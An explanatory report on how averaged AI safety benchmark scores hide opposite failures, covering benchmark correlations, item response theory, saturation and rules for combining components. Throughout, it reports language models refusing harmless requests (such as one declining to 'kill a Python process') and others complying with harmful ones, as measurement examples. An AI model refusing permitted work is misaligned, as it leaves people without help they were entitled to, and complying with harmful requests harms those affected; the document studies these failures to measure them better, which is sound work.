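# How composite safety scores hide opposite failures, and how to report results so that they stay visible

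## How opposite failures cancel in one score

A composite safety score combines several separate measurements of an AI system, called components, into one number. For a language model, one component might be the share of harmful requests it refuses, and another the share of harmless questions it answers. The simplest composite is an average. HELM Safety, a public test suite from Stanford University, runs each model through five benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) and publishes the mean on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

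Developers use safety scores to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved after each stage of training, and the last checkpoint is not always the safest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, partly with the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% at the end of one training branch, but an earlier checkpoint in that branch had an even lower rate. A developer using only this figure would ship the earlier checkpoint without knowing how many harmless questions it refused. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a fuller view by reporting scores on both HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. One comparison model scores 99.7 on HarmBench and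 87.9 on XSTest, while an Olmo checkpoint scores 66.5 and 93.0.

Microsoft publishes leaderboards for quality, safety, cost and throughput to help buyers choose a model from its catalog. It bases the safety ranking on aggregated attack success rates (the share of attempts that draw out harmful content) on HarmBench, and concedes that no single open-source benchmark covers safety in full.

Researchers rank methods, and regulators want to know whether a system meets a rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. One of them, AIR 2024, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies, so that officials can compare a model's refusal rate with what the law requires.

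In each case, someone uses a total score to draw a conclusion about a particular behavior. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HELM Safety, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety. They object that two models with the same total can differ sharply on a specific behavior, and that safety decisions often depend on specific behaviors.

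### Three models with the same average

Take three imaginary models and a composite with two components, equally weighted. "Benign" means harmless.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Benign requests answered | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Suppose three models each receive 500 harmful and 500 benign requests. Model A carries out 25 harmful requests and needlessly refuses 225 benign ones, an over-refusal rate of 45%. Model B carries out 225 harmful requests, a harmful compliance rate of 45%, and refuses 25 benign ones. Model C makes 125 mistakes of each kind. Each model makes 250 mistakes in 1,000 requests, so all three get an average score of 75%. Someone who sees only that score can't tell whether a model is obstructive, dangerous or a moderate amount of both.

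Real models come close to this pattern. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports both failure rates for 21 openly available models. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.67% of benign prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.46% of toxic ones. Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and produced unsafe content for 4.36% of toxic ones. Averaging the two success rates, as in the table above, gives the models nearly equal scores of 97.9 and 97.7, even though the smaller model refuses about fourteen times as many benign prompts and the larger one complies harmfully about nine times as often. The second ratio is less reliable because other AI models judged the answers, and when the paper compared two such judges, they agreed almost perfectly on refusals but rather poorly on harmful compliance.

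Equal weighting is also a choice. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that combining the two refusal errors into one number means giving each error a weight and assuming what share of requests are unsafe. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, A makes 410 mistakes and B makes 90, although neither model has changed. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign counterpart and charts the two scores separately.

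In both rows of the table, a higher percentage is better. A component's orientation is the end of its scale that counts as better, and it differs between common safety measures. On Microsoft's leaderboards, higher is better for accuracy and lower is better for attack success rate. Suppose an analyst enters "harmful requests carried out" in place of "harmful requests refused" and forgets to reverse it. The composite now rises when a model carries out more harmful requests, so model A scores 30 (the average of 5 and 55) and model B scores 70 (the average of 45 and 95).

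### Three ways to lose the information

Some components have a right amount, and a model can miss it on either side. The right amount is the target. A model overshoots when it goes too far and undershoots when it does not go far enough. The signed deviation is the measured value minus the target, with the plus or minus sign kept. Imagine a developer who wants a model to attach a warning to 40% of its answers to medical questions and 20% of its answers to legal ones:

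- Medical questions: target 40, measured 50, signed deviation +10.
- Legal questions: target 20, measured 10, signed deviation −10.

The average deviation is zero, the same as for a model that hits both targets exactly, because the two errors have opposite signs and cancel. An analyst who drops the signs before averaging gets 10 instead, which shows that the model misses but not in which direction.

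Models A and B show a different loss. Here more is better on both components, and every shortfall from 100 has the same sign (−5 and −45 for A), so nothing cancels. A good result on one component makes up for a bad result on the other, which is compensation:

- Model A: 95 + 55 = 150, average 75.
- Model B: 55 + 95 = 150, average 75.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average with positive weights can rank a system that fails completely on the most important component above one that is middling on every component. It calls this "compensatory masking". If the most important component has weight *w*, a system that scores 0 on it and a perfect 1 on all the others totals 1 − *w*. A system that scores *b* on every component totals *b*, so the first system wins whenever *b* is between 0 and 1 − *w*. With five equally weighted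 components, the first system totals 0.8 and beats a system that scores 0.7 on all five. The paper still accepts composites for ranking systems that already meet a safety requirement, but not as evidence that a system meets it.

Opposite errors can also vanish inside a single component, before anyone forms a composite. Suppose an evaluator sends model C equal numbers of harmful and benign requests and records only how often it refuses. The correct overall rate is 50%:

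- Harmful requests: C should refuse 100% and refuses 75%, a signed deviation of −25.
- Benign requests: C should refuse 0% and refuses 25%, a signed deviation of +25.

C's overall refusal rate is exactly 50%, which looks perfect, but the model is wrong on a quarter of the cases it receives. Publishing every component of the score would not reveal these errors, because they cancel within a single component. To find them, the evaluator has to go back to the cases and sort them.

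An overall score can also hide differences between demographic groups. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about such groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of benign prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas also report that the model's rate of harmful compliance ranged from 0.04% to 0.20% across groups, but these differences deserve much less weight because changing the judge moved the overall rate from 0.11% to 1.12%.

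HarmBench can also give the same score to models that fail on different types of request. In HELM Safety's data, Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of its items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A model that fails every scenario item and passes the rest scores about 75%, as does a model that fails every copyright item and passes the rest. Yet Stewart and colleagues argue that success on the copyright items depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, and has little to do with whether it recognizes a harmful request.

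Changes in performance can cancel too. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites experiments in which adding irrelevant text to a task improved results on some items and worsened them on others. Average accuracy barely changed, even though results on the worst-affected items dropped substantially.

### Why the two failures often arrive together

One setting often affects both over-refusal and harmful compliance, so offsetting errors occur more often than they would by chance. A developer who makes a model stricter about refusing will usually stop more harmful requests and turn away more benign ones. Models A and B could be the same model at two levels of strictness, with C halfway between them. As the developer tightens the setting from B to A, the model loses a point on benign requests for each point it gains on harmful ones, and the average stays at 75. Unlearning, which removes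 the influence of chosen data from a trained model, can involve a similar tradeoff, because a stronger setting erases more of the unwanted material and may damage more of what should stay.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes refusals of benign requests to the common practice of training models on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with wording that tends to accompany it, including innocent wording, and can then refuse benign requests that contain the same wording. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a Llama-2 model that declined to explain how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) on the grounds that it could not help harm a living being.

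Safety training can make a model refuse many more benign requests and still leave it unsafe on some harmful ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that had extra safety training. Both versions reached 100% safety on harmful requests that they could retrieve directly from a long text, but refusals of benign XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in the first version and 36.4% in the second. When they had to assemble the harmful request from scattered fragments, 18% of answers from the first version and 45% from the second were still unsafe.

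Stanford HAI's *AI Index* makes the broader claim that training techniques aimed at one dimension of responsible AI, such as privacy, fairness or safety, "consistently degraded others". The claim rests on three studies, which support a narrower statement.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, trained image classifiers to identify gender in four datasets and tried several methods for improving one property at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that attackers cannot identify individual records, improved privacy but reduced explainability, fairness and accuracy. Every method they describe made at least one property worse, but data augmentation (training on more varied images) improved robustness, explainability and accuracy with only minor losses in privacy and fairness.

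*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies small models that several institutions train jointly without pooling their data. One parameter sets how much weight the training gives to the institutions with the worst results. With differential privacy, raising that weight lowered accuracy and made privacy attacks more successful. Two encryption-based methods kept privacy steadier but needed more computation. The *AI Index* also attributes a 14.8-point fall in accuracy on Alzheimer's scans to this study, but that figure does not appear in the paper's main text.

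In the remaining study, Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 existing language models and found that none led on all three of robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic output. They did not train any models, so their results cannot show that training for one goal harmed another.

A fair summary of the three studies would be that improving one goal often degraded others in small and specialized systems. Stanford HAI acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that the studies concern specific tasks, and that the size and direction of a trade-off depend on the method and the data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a wider review, covers every pair among five such goals and describes the conflicts that can arise, but does not settle how common they are.

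Lower over-refusal does not always come with higher harmful compliance. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. These results are compatible with a trade-off within each model, because models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, and a model that distinguishes them better can improve on both measures.

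The correlation is also near zero in large part because of Airavata. Without that model, the correlation between the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.4, which suggests a moderate trade-off among the rest. Some training methods seem to avoid this trade-off. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that spreads safety behavior more widely through a model. The method raised over-refusal slightly in Gemma-2-2B-IT and either didn't change it or slightly reduced it in the other models tested.

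## Checking that the components point the same way

The first step in building a composite score is to see how its components vary together across models. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. It is positive when models that do well on one component tend to do well on the other, and negative when they tend to do badly on the other. Models A, B and C have the same average, so the correlation between their two components is exactly −1.

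A correlation table needs only each model's score on each benchmark. Two 2026 studies also used the answers to individual test items, which can show whether a single benchmark measures one thing.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Both studies rely on item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is at the same time. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

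P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for an item with a discrimination of 3.

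In this formula, "ability" means only the tendency to give whatever response the benchmark counts as a pass. On HarmBench that response is a refusal, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have a very high ability.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks to identify a smaller number of underlying variables, called factors, that could produce those correlations. If all the benchmarks measured the same thing, one factor would account for most of the differences between models.

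### Eight benchmarks and at least two abilities

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item they kept. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%.

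The largest factor was named refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all test whether models refuse harmful requests, are at one end of it. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts that models often refuse, is at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that did better on harmful requests tended to do worse on benign ones. This was not caused by a reversed scale, since a higher score was better on every benchmark by that benchmark's own standard.

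Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation across 21 models, which suggests that the relationship between the components depends on the models and prompts compared. A team should therefore compute the correlation for its own models and prompts rather than rely on a published figure.

The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer. The pairing is surprising because Do-Not-Answer is a collection of harmful requests built to test refusal. Yet the truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it will add to an average.

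A third factor, called contextual harm, consists of another set of harmful requests, AdvBench, and a health benchmark, Health-ORSC. These are the only two benchmarks in the study scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The statistical criteria differed on whether to keep two factors or three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

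### What happens when one component is reversed

The same study compares several ways of combining the benchmarks, including an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The correlations between the three pairs are 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67, and their mean is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means refusing more benign prompts, makes the two negative correlations positive. The mean becomes (0.89 + 0.77 + 0.67) / 3, or 0.78.

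To see what this does to the composite, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well a model's answers to 25 items could predict its full composite score. They held out a quarter of the models and gave each held-out model 25 items, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. "Recovery" is the correlation between the ranking by predicted scores and the ranking by full scores, averaged over 20 random splits of the models. A recovery of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

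| Composite | Mean signed correlation | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as usually scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| All eight benchmarks, as usually scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Recovery is high when the components rise and fall together, because an answer on one then helps predict answers on the others. Across seven composites, those whose components agreed more in sign were easier to recover (rank correlation 0.93). However, the seven composites share many benchmarks, so they are not independent tests.

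Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also helped when the items were chosen at random. With 25 random items, recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks rose from 0.65 to 0.82, which is higher than the 0.79 that careful item selection achieved without the reversal.

A coherent composite can still be the wrong one. The table below shows models A, B and C with the same reversal applied, along with a perfect model and a model that refuses everything.

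| | A | B | C | Perfect | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 55 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign requests answered | 55 | 95 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Average as usually scored | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| Average with the benign component reversed | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The reversed average ranks A, B and C correctly by strictness, but strictness is not the same as safety. A model that refuses everything gets the highest score, and the perfect model ties with C. The usual average puts the perfect model first but does not separate A from B. It takes two numbers to describe both how strict a model is and how well it distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

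If two components correlate negatively because one has the wrong orientation, reversing that one fixes the score. If both orientations are right, as they are here, the negative correlation reflects a real trade-off, and reversing a component would only hide it.

### Counting one behavior several times

High positive correlations cause a different problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behavior that several benchmarks measure. Suppose a developer adds a second benchmark of harmful requests to the running example, and each model refuses the same share as on the first. A's average rises to 81.7, B's falls to 68.3 and C's stays at 75. The tied models now have a clear ranking, although the developer has learned nothing new about them.

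In the eight-benchmark suite, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB together have three times the weight of OR-Bench-Hard. If a stricter version of a model gains 10 points on each of the three and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, the overall average rises by 2.5 points. A developer could therefore improve the score just by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) has a similar imbalance among its five components. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam all test how models respond to attempts to draw out harmful content, and BBQ tests for social bias. Only the harmless prompts in XSTest test for over-refusal, so over-refusal makes up less than a fifth of the final score.

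### Components that no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared score so close to its maximum that their scores hardly distinguish them. Including a saturated benchmark in an average adds nearly the same amount to every model's composite score and makes differences on the other components look smaller.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM Safety results for six models as of November 2025. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. No model scored below 0.92 on any of the other four benchmarks. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 across the five benchmarks and Grok-4 averaged 0.84, with HarmBench accounting for about four fifths of that gap. A reader who saw only Grok-4's average would have little reason to suspect that it included a score of 0.40.

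Stewart and colleagues found the same pattern in a later release of HELM Safety with 81 models. They looked at the four datasets that could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, and counted an answer as a pass only if both AI judges gave it a perfect score. Average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, and 0.67 on HarmBench. They judged the first three saturated and analyzed only HarmBench in detail.

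However, the judgment of a benchmark depends on the criterion. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a database entry based on the same release and number of models, marks HarmBench as saturated too. Both judgments can be right, because a test may separate weak models from strong ones without separating the strongest from each other.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation at the top with an index that runs from 0 to 1. The index compares the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty expected from a test of that length. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

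The index is sensitive to one setting. To stop very long benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. For a 400-item benchmark on which the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95%, the index is 0.77 (high saturation) with the default setting, but below 0.01 (very low) if all 400 items count. When Akhtar and colleagues counted all items across their 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. The index is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to whether a particular one has passed a given threshold.

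A saturated safety test can still be worth running. Kaiyom and colleagues included SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound because its requests are obviously harmful, which makes any failure informative. Such a failure is more useful when reported separately as a warning than when averaged into a composite score, which it may lower by only a few hundredths.

### Different behaviors inside HarmBench

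Stewart and colleagues tested whether one ability could explain the HarmBench results by fitting statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicting the other 20%. The best version with a single ability gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct, scenario and copyright requests raised this to about 77%. (These figures are geometric means, converted from the paper's log-loss scores.)

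Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Ability on them correlated at 0.45 with ability on direct requests and 0.60 with ability on scenario requests, while those two abilities correlated at 0.79 with each other. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but by a much smaller margin. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, reached a compatible result with 100 open-weight models, finding that HarmBench's copyright questions were much less aligned with safety than its other questions.

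The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured only the tendency to refuse harmful requests, models from the two developers with equal refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. One statistical test flagged 13 of 398 items where they were not, and a second flagged 17. The researchers set the threshold so that, if there were no developer differences, there would be only a 5% chance of flagging even one item.

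Such flags can arise when models with the same total fail different types of request. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately within each type of request, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1 on the main test and from 17 to 2 on the second test.

This doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The separate ability estimates come from the same items the researchers tested, so real differences between developers can show up in those estimates rather than as flagged items. The flags also don't indicate which developer's models are safer. A comparison of closed and open models flagged no items, even though the closed models passed 78% of items on average and the open ones 51%.

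### How few models there are

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and far fewer items. AI benchmarks have more items than models. Stewart and colleagues used 398 items and 81 models, including 21 models from OpenAI and only 11 from Anthropic. One dataset in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has 29 models and 11,435 items. Models from the same developer also share data and training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

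Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable the estimates can be by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions about which values were plausible raised the figure to 76%, and they use these steadier estimates throughout the study.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Some standard estimation tools could not handle large benchmarks. Faster tools could, but they sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item properties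 well. They advise analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the method recovers the values they put in. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), with 29 models and 428 items, likewise found its statistics informative only after comparing each with simulated data of the same size.

The conclusion that a single score is not enough to summarize safety is better supported than the estimate for any particular item. Both studies reached it by more than one method. Their results still depend on automated judges, and neither study tested whether benchmark scores predict how a model behaves in use. The HELM audit also covers only HELM's version of HarmBench, which sends each request directly, while the original applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests.

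A plain correlation table needs fewer models, but a small sample still limits what it can show. With ten independent models and an observed correlation of −0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to −0.13, so the correlation is fairly certain to be negative, but its size is unclear. With an observed correlation of −0.4, the interval includes zero, so ten models are too few to establish even the sign.

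### Checklist before averaging

- **Correlation table with signs:** Write down what a high score means on each component. Then correlate every pair across the models that the score will rank. Where a correlation is negative, look for a component with the wrong orientation and correct it. If there is none, report the two components separately.
- **Saturation check:** Compare the spread of scores on each component with its margin of error. If the models are too close to tell apart, leave the component out of the average and list any failures on it separately.
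- **Double-counting check:** Look for groups of components with high positive correlations, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at 0.89. Give each group the weight of one component, or explain why it deserves more.

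## Choosing a rule for combining components

After checking that the components point the same way, a team has to choose a formula that combines them into one number. The formula determines compensability, which is how much a good result on one component can make up for a bad result on another. The standard reference is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as a guide to building country rankings. The same formulas work for AI models.

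### Five rules

In the table, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are a model's component scores, which run from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on add up to 1. *M* is the mean of the component scores and *S* is their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the mean. The results give harmful and benign requests equal weight.

| Rule | Formula | A and B | C | Refuses everything |
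|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … | 72.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 / (*w*₁/*x*₁ + *w*₂/*x*₂ + …) | 69.7 | 75 | 0 |
| Mean with a penalty for imbalance | *M* − *S*²/*M* | 69.7 | 75 | 0 |
| Minimum | the lowest *x* | 55 | 75 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. With equal weights, a model can offset any loss on one component with an equal gain on another. The mean suits components that measure the same behavior, such as several sets of direct harmful requests. It works less well when components interact. The OECD handbook cites evidence that acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects, which an index that adds them up would miss.

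The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so one low score pulls the result down further than it would in an arithmetic mean. Training slides from the Joint Research Centre (Caperna, in *Aggregation methods*) compare three options scored on "safe" and "yummy". The first scores 9 and 2, the second 1 and 10, and the third 5 and 5. Their arithmetic means are 5.5, 5.5 and 5.0, but their geometric means are 4.2, 3.2 and 5.0, so the balanced option moves from last place to first.

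The geometric mean also rises more when a given gain goes to the weakest component. In another of Caperna's examples, a country scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drink and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either drink or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean from 6.7 to 7.0. The geometric mean rises from 4.9 to 5.1 if the point goes to drink, and to 5.9 if it goes to sanitation.

The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance more heavily. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it detects). The harmonic mean suits pairs of components where a system can get a perfect score on one by failing the other, as a model does when it refuses every request.

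The minimum allows no compensation between components. Model A, at 95 and 55, ties with a model that scores 55 on both, and its developer cannot raise the composite by improving the stronger component. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error, because the lowest of several noisy results is often low partly by chance. If ten components all have a true value of 75 and their measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the expected minimum is only about 72.

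*Measuring Well-Being Over Time* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2018) starts from the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty for unbalanced scores. Model A has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20, so its penalty is 20²/75, or 5.3 points. With two equally weighted components, the result always equals the harmonic mean, because *M*² − *S*² equals *x*₁ × *x*₂. However, with the penalty form an analyst can report the mean and the penalty separately, which shows how many points a model lost to imbalance.

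If the components are raw percentages, the penalty can make the total fall when one component improves. A model that scores 10 on each of five components gets a total of 10. If one component rises to 100 and the others stay the same, the mean rises to 28, but the penalty is 46.3, so the total falls to −18.3. Rescaling the components to values around 100 first, as is usual for this index, keeps the penalty small.

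Four of the five rules belong to one family. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, describe the power mean of order *r*:

(*w*₁*x*₁^*r* + *w*₂*x*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*)

An *r* of 1 gives the arithmetic mean and an *r* of −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the minimum as *r* falls toward minus infinity. Lower values of *r* penalize imbalance more heavily, and how heavily to penalize it is a value judgment that test results cannot settle. Mariani (2024) compared such rules on the United Nations' Human Development Index, a ranking of countries, and found that the geometric mean gave the ranking closest to those of the other power means, so it is a reasonable default for a team with no firm view.

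Mazziotta and Pareto suggest reporting an interval from the minimum to the arithmetic mean instead of a single value. A and B would each get 55 to 75, and C would get the single point 75. A wider interval means less balanced scores. The intervals also show which rankings depend on the rule. In data on well-being in Italian regions, Valle d'Aosta has a slightly higher mean than Liguria (101.2 against 100.6) but a lower minimum (89.4 against 92.4), so either region can rank higher, depending on the rule. Calabria's minimum (81.7) is higher than Sicily's mean (81.6), so Calabria ranks higher under every power mean from the minimum to the arithmetic mean.

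No rule in the table separates A from B, because with equal weights, swapping a model's two scores doesn't change any result. A harmonic mean of 69.7 next to an arithmetic mean of 75 shows that a model is unbalanced, but not whether it is too strict or too permissive.

### Weights are rates of exchange

The OECD handbook points out that in arithmetic and geometric means, weights set the rate at which one component can be traded for another, although people usually choose them to reflect how important each component is. In an arithmetic mean, one point on the first component is worth *w*₁/*w*₂ points on the second. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.7 and answering benign ones has a weight of 0.3, a 2.3-point gain in answering benign requests makes up for a one-point drop in refusing harmful ones. The handbook gives the example of the Technology Achievement Index, where equal weights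 would make it acceptable to give up 2% of patents for a 2% increase in electricity consumption.

In a geometric mean, the trade-off rate between components depends on the model's current scores as well as the weights. A small gain on the first component raises the mean (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*x*₂/*x*₁) times as much as the same gain on the second. With equal weights, a small gain on harmful requests raises the mean about 0.6 times as much as the same gain on benign requests for model A (55/95), and about 1.7 times as much for model B (95/55).

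Even a small change in weights can decide which model wins. If *w* is the weight on harmful requests, the arithmetic means are:

- Model A: 95*w* + 55(1 − *w*) = 55 + 40*w*
- Model B: 55*w* + 95(1 − *w*) = 95 − 40*w*
- Model C: 75

A beats B exactly when *w* is more than 0.5. At 0.51, A leads by 75.4 to 74.6, and at 0.49, B leads by the same margin. Someone who had already seen the results could choose the winner with a change to *w* that looks trivial. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore asks teams to fix their weights before they see any test results.

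C never ranks first outright with an arithmetic mean. It ranks first with a geometric mean when the weight on harmful requests is between 43% and 57%, and with a harmonic mean when that weight is between 37% and 63%. It always ranks first with the minimum, which has no weights.

The OECD handbook describes several ways to choose weights. In a budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the components. This works for up to about 10 or 12 components, but experts may give more points to problems that need urgent attention than to those that matter most. Conjoint analysis asks people to choose between complete scenarios and infers from their choices how much of one component they would trade for another. Weights set these same trade-offs, so this method matches their function more closely. For example, someone who would accept up to three more points of over-refusal to remove one point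 of harmful compliance has in effect chosen weights of 0.75 for harmful compliance and 0.25 for over-refusal.

Correlation alone is a poor reason to reduce a component's weight. In an index of how ready companies were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. According to the handbook, these could count one thing twice or measure two aspects of adopting technology, depending on what the index is for.

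The choice of rule can matter as much as the weights. The handbook compares four sets of weights, each applied to all 23 countries it takes from the Technology Achievement Index. South Korea ranks between second and fifth across the four sets. With equal weights, switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean moves South Korea from fifth to sixteenth and Belgium from fourteenth to ninth.

An analyst who wants weights to express importance can compare models in pairs. On each component, the better model of the pair receives that component's full weight, and the model with more total weight wins the pair. Caperna lists as advantages that the method needs no common scale and that extreme values cannot distort it. It also ignores the size of each lead, so a one-point lead counts as much as a forty-point lead. With equal weights, A, B and C all tie. If harmful requests have even slightly more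 than half the weight, A beats C, C beats B, and the results on benign requests no longer matter. The method makes more sense with many components, none of which has more than half the weight.

### How much each rule can hide

With five equally weighted components, a system that scores 0 on the critical component and 1 on the other four has an arithmetic mean of 0.8, which is higher than that of an adequate system that scores 0.7 on all five. The paper on financial documents proves the general case. It is purely theoretical, but its arithmetic holds in any field.

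The other rules offer more protection. The table shows the critical score below which a system with a perfect 1 on the other four components ranks behind the adequate one.

| Rule | Lowest critical score that still wins or ties |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 |
| Mean with a penalty for imbalance | 0.17 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0.70 |

With a geometric mean, a zero on any component makes the composite score zero, but high scores on the other components can still offset a very poor one. A system that refuses only 20% of the most dangerous requests and is perfect on everything else scores 0.72, higher than the adequate system.

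A larger weight on the critical component helps, but only a few components can have a large enough weight. With an arithmetic mean, the weight would have to be more than 0.3 to stop a system that scores zero on that component from beating the one that scores 0.7 on every component. Weights add up to 1, so at most three components can have this protection. A gate, which is a separate limit on one component, avoids the problem because it uses no weight.

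### When lower scores are better

The geometric and harmonic means penalize imbalance only if higher scores are better. Many safety benchmarks report failure rates, and applying these means to failure rates rewards imbalance. Model A fails on 5% of harmful requests and 45% of benign ones, while C fails on 25% of each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 25%, but A's geometric mean is 15% and C's is 25%, so A appears much safer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect geometric mean of 0%, because its failure rates are 0% and 100%.

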